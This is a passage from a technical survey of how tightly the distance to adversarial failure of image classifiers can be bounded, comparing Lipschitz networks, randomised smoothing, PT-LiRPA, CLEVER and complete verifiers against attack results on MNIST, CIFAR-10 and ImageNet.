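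Each training update multiplies a matrix by another that is very nearly orthogonal, and the accumulated error is corrected once per pass through the data. The lower bound depends on this correction, because if each of 64 layers could stretch a change in its input by 0.1%, L could be as high as 1.066.

### What the architecture costs in accuracy

The results below all come from Hu and colleagues' comparison and are for networks trained without synthetic images. AOL dates from 2022, LiResNet from 2023 and BRONet from 2025.

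| Network | Images | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 86 million | ImageNet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
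| LiResNet, 51 million | ImageNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Accuracy has improved quickly but remains low on ImageNet. GoogLeNet, the ordinary network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested in 2015, classified 68.7% of photographs correctly, more than the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt. The radii are also small. A change of l2 size 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

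The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separately trained networks, so no single network achieves both certified accuracies in the table. Training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Similarly, among the CIFAR-10 results, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy.

Designers can control this trade-off through the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. But if training applies a large factor before computing the loss, even small margins give a low loss, and training can focus on labelling more images correctly. With a small factor, widening existing margins reduces the loss more. *LiST* treats this factor as part of the Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it to choose between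 accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel of an image.

Larger networks can have higher certified accuracy, at least up to a point. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. Doubling the depth of another network from 64 to 128 layers barely changed certified accuracy, which was 26.9% before and 26.8% after. On CIFAR-10, their larger network had higher clean accuracy than their smaller one but lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic training images, a still larger network reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at that radius.

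### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. The standard version, published by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and runs the original network, called the base network, on the result. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base network is most likely to give under this noise.

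Let p be the probability that the base network gives the true label when the noise is centred on x, and let A be the set of inputs to which it gives that label. If we move the centre to x + δ, the probability of landing in A changes. To find how far it can fall, compare the two noise densities at a point z. The density around x + δ divided by the density around x is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

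which grows as z moves in the direction of δ. Of all sets that have probability p around x, the one that loses the most is therefore the half-space that lies furthest back along δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The half-space then contains the points whose component along δ, measured from x, is at most σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the centre by δ shifts the noise by ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub> along that direction, so whatever the true shape of A,

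$$\Pr[\text{true label at }x+\delta]\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right side stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub> is less than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Within this radius, the true label has a probability above one half, so the smoothed classifier returns it. If p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. At a distance of 0.5, the true label still has a probability of at least 0.91.

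This is the one-sided form, which uses only the true label's probability and allows for all the remaining probability going to a single wrong label. If every wrong label has probability at most q, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2. This equals the one-sided radius when q = 1 − p and is larger when the base network's mistakes are divided among several labels.

### The confidence level and the sampling ceiling

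Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, counts how many get the true label, and calculates a lower confidence limit for p. With an error probability of 0.001, this limit exceeds p at most once in a thousand repetitions on average. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the true label, the limit is about 0.989. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p were known to be 0.99.

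The number of samples also sets a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the true label, p may be slightly below 1. The smallest value consistent with this result at an error of 0.001 satisfies

$$p^{100{,}000}=0.001,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5 the method therefore cannot certify more than 1.91, however far away the nearest failure is. A million samples raise the ceiling only to 4.35σ, and a thousand lower it to 2.46σ. More noise raises it in proportion, but the base network must then recognise noisier images.

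The error probability of 0.001 applies to each input separately, so one false radius among 1,000 certified images would be unsurprising. Using an error probability of 0.000001 for each image gives 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 radii are valid, and lowers the ceiling on the radius only to about 3.64σ.

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate too high for security-critical uses. That is a strict standard, since deterministic verifiers sometimes produce false proofs because of bugs or rounding. Their objection to the amount of computation is harder to answer, because certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes. They note that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images.

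### The smoothed classifier is not the network inside it

A smoothing radius is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's distance to failure, not the base network's. Suppose the base network is right everywhere except in a ball of radius 0.001 whose centre is 0.01 from x. Its distance to failure at x is 0.009. In an input space with thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 will almost never move x into that ball, so p is almost exactly 1 and the smoothed classifier's certified radius reaches its ceiling of 1.91.

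To benefit from the smoothing radius, the deployed system has to answer with the smoothed classifier, which means running the base network many times for each input. These runs only estimate which label is most likely, so the system's answer can occasionally differ from the exact smoothed classifier's.

The radius is also an l2 radius. Dividing it by √n gives a valid but weak l-infinity radius. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

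### PT-LiRPA

Linear bound propagation relies on lower and upper limits for each neuron's input, which become very loose on deep networks. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate them by sampling instead. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs up to 350,000 random inputs from the ball through the network and records the lowest and highest values at each neuron. It then widens this range, because the true extremes almost certainly lie outside it. If Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> are the two lowest values, the new lower limit is

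$$Y_1-\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-\eta)^{-a}-1},$$

where η is the accepted error probability for this limit and a is an estimate, from the same samples, of how values thin out towards the minimum. The upper limit is similar. The method then computes linear bounds from these limits as usual.

For a network with N neurons, Marzari and colleagues state that all the limits are correct with probability at least 1 − 2Nη. If they are, the linear bound holds at every input in the ball. The probability is over the random draw of samples, so 99% confidence does not mean that 99% of the inputs in the ball are safe. Marzari and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no assumption about how the neuron values are distributed, but it guarantees the linear bound only for a chosen fraction of the ball, such as 99.9%. This does not give a lower bound on the distance to failure, because the remaining 0.1%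 could contain a failure close to x.

The stronger result relies on extreme value theory, which assumes that the lowest sampled values follow the pattern expected near the true minimum. In high dimensions, these values may be far from that minimum. For example, a neuron that adds up 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 784, but the largest sum among 350,000 random inputs is typically about 75. Interval arithmetic finds this simple neuron's range exactly, but sampling may miss the extremes of deeper neurons in the same way.

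The reported gain of up to 3.31 times is relative to PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic method. It comes from ten images on a fully connected CIFAR network, where the average l-infinity radius was 0.0087 with PT-LiRPA and 0.0026 with PROVEN. On the same network, CROWN gave a radius of 0.0024 that holds with certainty. On the smallest MNIST network, the gain over PROVEN was only 0.4%. With newer relaxations such as alpha-CROWN, adding PT-LiRPA increased the radius by 40% to 86%.

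Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% overall confidence for the comparison with PROVEN, but this is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments. The guaranteed confidence for a network with N neurons is 1 − 2Nη, so 99% confidence with 1,024 neurons requires η to be at most about 0.000005. When they varied η on an MNIST network of this size, PT-LiRPA was tighter than alpha-CROWN only for values of 0.005 and above, a thousand times larger. At η = 0.005 the formula gives −9.2, so there is no guarantee at that setting.

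Searching for the largest radius weakens the guarantee further, because the experiments computed the neuron limits about 12 to 25 times per image, depending on the network. If each computation had a 1% chance of error, the final radius could be wrong up to 12% of the time on the network with the 3.31-fold gain, and up to 25% of the time on the smallest MNIST network. The large radii may still be correct, but they are not verified lower bounds, and the stated 99% guarantee looks too high.

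PT-LiRPA may be more useful for deciding where further verification is worthwhile. On 24 instances from a TinyImageNet benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 safe, found three failures and left six undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it reported all six undecided instances as safe and took less than a third of the time.

### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates a valid lower bound on the distance to failure. Let G be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. The margin m(x) can fall by at most G per unit of distance within the ball, so the distance to failure is at least the smaller of m(x)/G and R. G is too hard to compute on a large network, so CLEVER samples gradients at random points in the ball, estimates G from them using extreme value theory, and computes its score from that estimate. If the samples miss a steep region, the estimate of G is too small and the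 score is too large, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where this happens. He put a staircase function in front of a network. The function rounds each pixel to one of a fixed set of levels. With 255 steps, the network works almost as before and is about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the CLEVER score takes its maximum value, R.

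CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced its jumps with very steep ramps to make it Lipschitz. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a one-pixel input, 200,000 random samples have an 82% chance of missing them all. He added that rounding on real hardware can flatten gradients in a similar way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it does. He also pointed out that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound and does not guarantee one.

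Six months later, CLEVER's designers argued in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that CLEVER is for people who know how their network works and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase were absent. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a staircase that reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3. With the runner-up label as the target, the score averaged 0.102 with the staircase and 0.142 for the original network, so the staircase no longer inflated it. Both averages were below 0.206, the average distance the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on the original network.

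The reply deals with staircases that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that estimates might be reasonable in that case. The reply does not turn the estimate into a bound. Computing gradients as if the staircase were absent also ignores its jumps, which can be large. At 3 bits, a pixel at brightness level 31 becomes 0 and one at level 32 stays at 32, so a change of one level in the image can reach the network as a change of 32. The average score is below the average attack distance, but scores for individual images could still exceed their true distances.

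### Large transformers

Transformers are networks built around attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input. The mixing weights depend on products of values computed from the input, so the output can change faster when those values are larger. Hu and colleagues note that attention's Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control. Their 2-billion-parameter network is not a transformer, because it replaces attention with shifts, though it keeps other design choices from the transformer era.

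Randomised smoothing works for large transformers because its derivation makes no assumptions about the base network. It can give a useful lower bound if the transformer recognises noisy images well, but the bound applies only to the smoothed version of the transformer.

Proofs for unmodified transformers are limited to small ones, such as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, where the best verifier left many instances unsolved. Neither the competition nor Hu and colleagues report a useful proven radius for an unmodified transformer with billions of parameters. Such a bound may exist, but without one, we know only that an image's distance to failure lies between zero and the distance at which an attack succeeds.

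## How wide the gap is on real classifiers

On small networks, a complete verifier can compute the exact distance to failure, so researchers can measure the error in the attack's upper bound. On larger networks they have only the upper and lower bounds, and they cannot tell how much of the gap between them comes from the attack and how much from the verifier.

### Attack distances against exact distances

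Marro and Lombardi compared attack distances with exact l-infinity distances on 18 small networks. They trained three architectures on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, each in three ways: ordinary training, training on adversarial examples, and training on adversarial examples while also removing small weights and keeping more ReLUs stable, which makes the exact distances faster to compute. The networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and five of the six architectures have a single hidden layer.

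On each image they ran seven attacks, including DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. MIPVerify then searched for the nearest adversarial example that exists, with a limit of two hours for its main run. Discarding the images on which MIPVerify crashed left 2,241 from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

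On average, the attack distances were 4.09% too high on MNIST and 2.21% too high on CIFAR-10, or gap ratios of 1.04 and 1.02. The table gives the overestimate for each network and, in brackets, the share of images that MIPVerify solved exactly.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% (95%) | 2.48% (99.6%) | 2.14% (82%) |
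| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% (75%) | 4.34% (86%) | 4.80% (76%) |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% (86%) | 8.76% (97%) | 4.84% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% (81%) | 4.42% (82.5%) | 0.26% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% (56%) | 3.17% (59%) | 1.38% (82%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% (100%) | 3.10% (100%) | 2.35% (100%) |

For every architecture, the attacks overestimated the distance more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. More computation made little difference. A version of the attack pool with far fewer iterations for most attacks did slightly worse on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10.

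The errors are also regular. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explains, on average, more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances. Marro and Lombardi used this regularity to predict, from an image's attack distance, a value that its true distance should fall below only 1% of the time. On images not used for the fit, it fell below this value between 0.91% and 1.22% of the time, depending on the network. These rates are close to the 1% target, but the value is not a verified lower bound because it is too high for about one image in a hundred. Fitting the line also requires exact distances for the same network.

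The published dataset UG100 contains all the adversarial examples from both the attacks and the solver. Developers can use it to compare an attack's result with the true distance, though only on these small networks, whereas AttackBench can only compare it with the best result of other attacks.

### How far the small-network result carries

Two earlier checks were narrower. According to Marro and Lombardi, Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner attack against exact distances in 2017, using 90 MNIST images and a network of about 20,000 parameters. Tjeng and colleagues compared an attack with exact results at a single radius and found that the attack missed few failures. This agrees with the later result but adds little about larger networks.

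Marro and Lombardi's averages leave out images for which MIPVerify did not establish the exact distance. These make up 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, but 44% of the cases for the CIFAR-10 B network with ordinary training. If the attack distances on those images were 20% too high, the average overestimate for that network would be roughly 10% instead of 1.44%.

The attacks' overestimates stay below 10% even on the networks with few or no missing images. MIPVerify solved every image on all three versions of CIFAR-10 C, where the attack distances were 2% to 3% too high. It solved 97% of the images on the adversarially trained MNIST C, which has the largest overestimate in the table, 8.76%. The missing images on the other networks could still be harder for the attacks as well as for the solver.

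More than half of the CIFAR-10 distances probably start from images that the network already gets wrong, whose distance to failure is zero. The networks with ordinary training classify 90% to 96% of MNIST images correctly but only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images, and the average over all nine CIFAR-10 networks is 45%. Marro and Lombardi define the distance by a change of prediction, and the only images they mention removing were removed because of solver problems. The comparison between the attacks and the solver is still fair, because both searched for a change of prediction, but it is partly based on images that would not matter for a failure bound.

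Network size is probably the most serious limitation. An attack has relatively few places to get stuck in a network with one hidden layer, and may have many more in a deep one. On large models, attack distances still fall when attackers try harder. On one ImageNet model, the pools of Scionis and colleagues found failures that AutoAttack had missed on at least 4.8% of the images, and no one knows how many the pools missed. It is reasonable to expect overestimates of 2% to 9% for small networks without masked gradients, but I would not extend that range to an ImageNet model.

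### Relaxed lower bounds against attack distances

When an input's exact distance to failure is impractical to compute, an attack can give an upper bound and a proof a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* compares these bounds on a range of fully connected and convolutional networks. Its upper bounds come from PGD, a fixed-radius gradient attack, and its lower bounds from three linear relaxations. The tightest relaxation takes so much computation that the comparison covers only ten images from each dataset.

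On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the median attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proven radius. Certified training brought the ratio below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks, including those with certified training. The choice among the three relaxations made too little difference to close the gap. Networks with random weights gave similar results, so training alone cannot explain the gap.

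With only ten images, an interval that contains the true median at least 95% of the time must run from the second-smallest value to the second-largest. The ratios are good evidence that a substantial gap exists but poor evidence of its exact size on any one network.

Most of this gap probably comes from the relaxations. In Marro and Lombardi's experiment, a pool of attacks overestimated distances by at most about 9%. If the PGD distances were 9% too high, correcting them would lower ratios of 1.5 and 5 only to about 1.4 and 4.6. A single attack may overestimate by more than the pool did, but the error would have to be much larger to explain a ratio of 5. Exact distances are known for Weng and colleagues' very small MNIST network, and there too nearly all of the gap came from the lower bound.

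### What a complete verifier leaves open

A complete verifier can tighten both the lower and upper bounds, provided its queries finish. Bosman and colleagues measured how often queries finish on networks with up to 260,000 neurons, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). They took 100 test images from each dataset and, for each network, kept those it classified correctly.

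They used the parallel search on the fully connected MNIST networks. On all the others they ran alpha-beta-CROWN on a graphics processor with ordinary binary search, because they had no reliable way to stop queries that had become redundant. The radii were 0.002 apart for all MNIST networks and 1/255 apart for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. Each query had a one-hour limit. Each bracket runs from the largest radius proved safe to the smallest radius with a known failure.

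They also retrained most of the networks on adversarial examples, made either in one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or in many steps with PGD. The brackets below are averaged over the solved images. The upper end of each bracket is the average lower bound plus the average gap, which the paper gives separately.

| Network | Neurons | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
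|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 0.031–0.033 | 0.174–0.177 | 0.268–0.271 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,000 | 0.073–0.076 | 0.223–0.226 | 0.290–0.293 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,000 | 0.138–0.150 | not tested | 0.159–0.196 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 8,000 | 0.127–0.143 | not tested | 0.133–0.186 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 6,000 | 0.002–0.010 | 0.036–0.053 | 0.006–0.029 |
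| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,000 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.017–0.044 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | 0.000–0.007 | 0.010–0.034 | 0.010–0.056 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,000 | 0.008–0.013 | 0.023–0.042 | 0.027–0.032 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 6,000 | 0.007–0.017 | 0.014–0.042 | 0.015–0.044 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 221,000 | 0–0.016 | 0–0.029 | 0–0.048 |

For the medium convolutional MNIST network, the PGD column reports results for training at radius 0.1. The same architecture trained at radius 0.3 has an average lower bound of 0.288 and an average upper bound of 0.324.

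The fully connected MNIST networks have gap ratios of at most about 1.06, and most of that gap comes from the spacing between tested radii. On the convolutional MNIST networks, the ratio ranges from 1.04, for a network trained with another robust training method called DiffAI, to 1.4. Of the three CIFAR-10 architectures trained with PGD or FGSM, two have a largest ratio of around 5. Where the average lower bound on CIFAR-10 rounds to zero, there is no useful ratio. The convolutional traffic-sign networks generally have a lower bound of exactly zero.

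 After PGD training, for example, the ratio is 4.8 on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network and 5.6 on the convolutional one.

The next table shows why the brackets widen. In each cell, the first number is the share of images with at least one time-out or error at a radius inside the bracket. The second is the share of images for which the verifier settled no queries.

| Network | Neurons | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
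|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 5%, 0% | 31%, 0% | 35%, 0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,000 | 19%, 0% | 36%, 0% | 31%, 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,000 | 76%, 0% | not tested | 98%, 0% |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 8,000 | 78%, 0% | not tested | 99%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 6,000 | 44%, 30% | 31%, 51% | 30%, 62% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,000 | 12%, 19% | 3%, 60% | not tested |
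| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | 39%, 22% | 44%, 54% | 51%, 47% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,000 | 25%, 0% | 66%, 0% | 67%, 0% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 6,000 | 63%, 0% | 76%, 0% | 85%, 0% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 221,000 | 85%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Adversarial training usually makes verification harder. It moves failures farther away, so the verifier has to check larger balls, in which more ReLUs are unstable. On the smaller MNIST network, FGSM training increased the number of time-outs from 3 to 209.

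Some of these gaps depend on the hardware and the choice of radii. On the convolutional traffic-sign networks, every unresolved query ended in an error rather than a timeout, which suggests that the processors' 11 GB of memory was the limit. A processor with more memory might narrow those brackets with the same algorithm. On the residual CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the average gap of 0.004 is a single step between radii. The verifier therefore did about as well as it could on the images it solved, and measuring how far below 1/255 the failures lie would require finer steps.

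Two published figures look wrong. The paper gives an average gap of 0.005 for the smaller traffic-sign network with PGD training. The average must be at least about 0.0065, because two-thirds of the images have an unresolved radius inside the bracket, so their brackets span at least two steps. For the medium convolutional MNIST network with PGD training at radius 0.1, one table gives 0% unsolved test images, but another lists 16 images with only time-outs and errors.

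### Images without a bracket

The average gap covers only solved images, and on CIFAR-10 the unsolved images can be the majority. For the fully connected network with PGD training, alpha-beta-CROWN settled no query for 29 of the 47 correctly classified test images (61.7%), so the average gap of 0.023 covers only the other 18.

For an unsolved image, the only available lower bound is zero, and the verifier gives no upper bound, though an attack could. In a separate test by Bosman and colleagues, PGD attacks of radius 8/255 (0.031) reduced this network's accuracy from 51.0% to 26.4%. The attacks therefore succeeded on about half of the images the network had classified correctly, so 0.031 is a plausible upper bound for a typical unsolved image.

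If all 29 unsolved images have a bracket from 0 to 0.031, the average lower bound over all 47 images drops from 0.006 to 0.002, while the average upper bound stays close to 0.03. The ratio of the averages rises from about 5 to about 13. The average width increases only from 0.023 to 0.028, so the absolute gap reflects little of this change. The median gap ratio is infinite because more than half of the images have a lower bound of zero.

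The gap is much wider without an attack. If each unsolved image had a bracket from 0 to 0.4, the largest radius tested, the average width would be 0.26, eleven times the published figure.

Averages over solved images can also mislead when comparing training methods. On this architecture, the verifier solved 70% of the images after ordinary training but 38% after PGD training, so the two averages cover different sets of images. Bosman and colleagues chose not to add images that were easier to verify, because this would have biased the results, and they excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from most of their further analysis.

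### Certified and attacked accuracy at one radius

Searching for each image's distance to failure takes many queries, so researchers usually test larger networks at a single radius. The true share of images that are safe at that radius lies between the certified accuracy and the attacked accuracy. The difference between these accuracies is the share of undecided images, whose lower and upper bounds fall on either side of the radius.

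Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure the attacked accuracy of seven-layer convolutional networks from 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN to measure their certified accuracy. The last column gives the attacked accuracy of each network's adversarially trained teacher.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Teacher's attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
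| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 33.16% |

The certified networks leave between 0.02% and 3.3% of the images undecided. For the teachers, the verifier tried ten images in each of the five settings and proved none of them, which Melis and colleagues report as a certified accuracy of about zero. At 95% confidence, ten failures are compatible with a provable share of up to 26%, which would still leave a wide gap in most of these settings.

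These bounds sometimes show which of two networks is more robust. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's attacked accuracy, so the student is safe on more test images than the teacher, regardless of how many undecided images are safe. In the other four settings, the student's certified accuracy is below the teacher's attacked accuracy, so either network could be more robust.

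SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is higher than the student's attacked accuracy of 36.69%, so SortNet is more robust than the student at this radius. The adversarially trained teacher's robust accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points higher than SortNet's, and may be far lower.

Networks can also rank in opposite orders on attacked and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues retrained their own method and a rival, CC-DIST, under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had the higher attacked accuracy, 69.97% against 68.38%, but the lower certified accuracy, 59.80% against 65.20%. For CC-DIST, 10.2% of the images withstood the attack but were not certified, so its true accuracy at this radius could be higher or lower than that of their method.

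The undecided share tends to grow on somewhat larger networks. SDP-CROWN left 9% of the images undecided on the 65,000-neuron CIFAR-10 network that Chiu and colleagues tested, even though their training had made the network unusually easy to verify.

Clean accuracy is a crude upper bound on the share of images that are safe at a given radius, because an image that the network already misclassifies is not safe at any radius. For the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues, the true share of safe ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 36/255 is between 41.2% and the network's clean accuracy of 57.0%. An attack could only narrow this range. For an ordinary or adversarially trained network of comparable size, the lower end would be at or near zero.

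### The gap for smoothed classifiers

Randomised smoothing gives a much larger lower bound on big networks, but the upper and lower bounds then apply to the smoothed classifier. The radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter is exact when the base network is linear. If x is l2 distance d from a flat boundary, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives d.

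With any other shape, the radius can be too small even if p is known exactly. Suppose the base network gives the correct label inside a slab that extends a distance σ on either side of x, and a single wrong label everywhere outside. A noisy copy of x lands inside the slab with probability 0.683, so the certified radius is 0.475σ. The smoothed classifier doesn't change its label until the input has moved 0.933σ across the slab, so the gap ratio is nearly 2. If the slab extends 2σ on either side, the certified radius is 1.69σ, the true distance is almost exactly 2σ, and the gap ratio falls to 1.18.

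The sampling ceiling widens the gap for inputs far from failure. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling is about 3.8σ, so an input whose true distance is 10σ has a gap ratio of at least 2.6.

The upper bound is also harder to obtain for the smoothed classifier, because an attack on the base network does not provide one. The attacker has to follow gradients averaged over many noisy copies of the input, then sample enough noisy copies of the resulting input to show that a wrong label is more likely than the true one. Like the lower bound, this upper bound holds only with high probability. Each step requires many passes through the network, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computation can take fewer steps and may stop farther from the nearest failure.

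### Which bound is usually the loose one

Measuring how much each bound contributes to the gap requires the exact answer, or at least a narrow range for it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* gives such ranges for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the share of test images that are misclassified or have a failure within the radius. PGD gives a lower limit on this share, and the relaxations give upper limits. The MIPVerify results, obtained with a one-hour time limit, lie between them.

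| Training | Radius | PGD | MIPVerify | Tightest linear program | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
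| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network with ordinary training at radius 0.02, PGD missed failures on at most 3.4% of the images, while the tightest linear program failed to verify at least 12.9% of the images, even though they are safe. The lower bound on the distance is therefore looser than the upper bound, as it is for the adversarially trained network at radius 0.03.

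At radius 0.05, MIPVerify left 41% of the images undecided on the network with ordinary training, even though that network has only 200 hidden neurons. PGD may have found every failure, in which case nearly all of the gap comes from the relaxation. It may instead have missed failures on all the undecided images, in which case nearly all of the gap comes from the attack.

Certified training can reverse the usual pattern, leaving the attack further from the truth than the proof. At radius 0.2, PGD missed failures on 2.5% of the images, while the tightest linear program was off by only 1.2%. At radius 0.3, the figures were 2.6% and 0.3%. The fast relaxation is still looser than the attack at both radii, so which method is closer also depends on how much computation goes into the proof. For the certified networks of Melis and colleagues, a few undecided images could therefore just as well be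 failures that AutoAttack missed as safe images that the verifier could not prove safe.

For small networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the lower bound is usually the loose one, often by a factor of 1.5 or more, while the upper bound from a good pool of attacks comes within a few percent of the true distance. Masked gradients are an exception, because they can make the upper bound far too high on a network of any size.

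On a large network without certified training, the lower bound is loose whenever the proven radius is near zero but the true distance is not. The upper bound from attacks might be within a few percent of the true distance, as on small networks, or several times too high. For a typical ImageNet classifier, neither stronger attacks nor current verifiers have ruled out the larger error.

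## How distances to failure are spread across inputs

The distance to failure usually varies a great deal from one input to the next. For every radius r, the cumulative curve of distances gives the share of inputs whose distance to failure is at most r:

$$F(r)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : d(x_i,y_i)\le r\}.$$

The curve F starts at the clean error, because misclassified inputs have a distance of zero, and rises towards 1. The share of inputs that are safe at radius r is 1 − F(r). Replacing each distance with its verified lower bound gives a curve that is never below F, and one minus that curve is the certified accuracy at each radius. Using the upper bounds from attacks instead gives a curve that is never above F, and one minus that curve is the attacked accuracy.

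We can also choose a share of inputs and read off the radius. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, suggest using the 5% quantile, the radius within which 5% of inputs have a failure. They leave out misclassified inputs, as Bosman and colleagues do, and this can change the answer considerably. If e is the clean error and G is the curve for correctly classified inputs only, then

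$$F(r)=e+(1-e)\,G(r).$$

Misclassified inputs have a distance to failure of zero, so with a clean error of 4%, the 5% quantile of distance over all inputs is roughly the 1% quantile over correctly classified inputs. The 5% quantile over all inputs is zero when the clean error is above 5%.

Misclassified inputs are at distance zero from failure, so the distribution of distances jumps at zero. Measuring their distance to a different prediction instead would hide this jump, because that distance can be positive. For a convolutional MNIST network, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proved that the prediction stays the same within an average radius of 0.0064 for ten misclassified images and 0.0175 for ten correctly classified ones.

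### Two networks whose order depends on the radius

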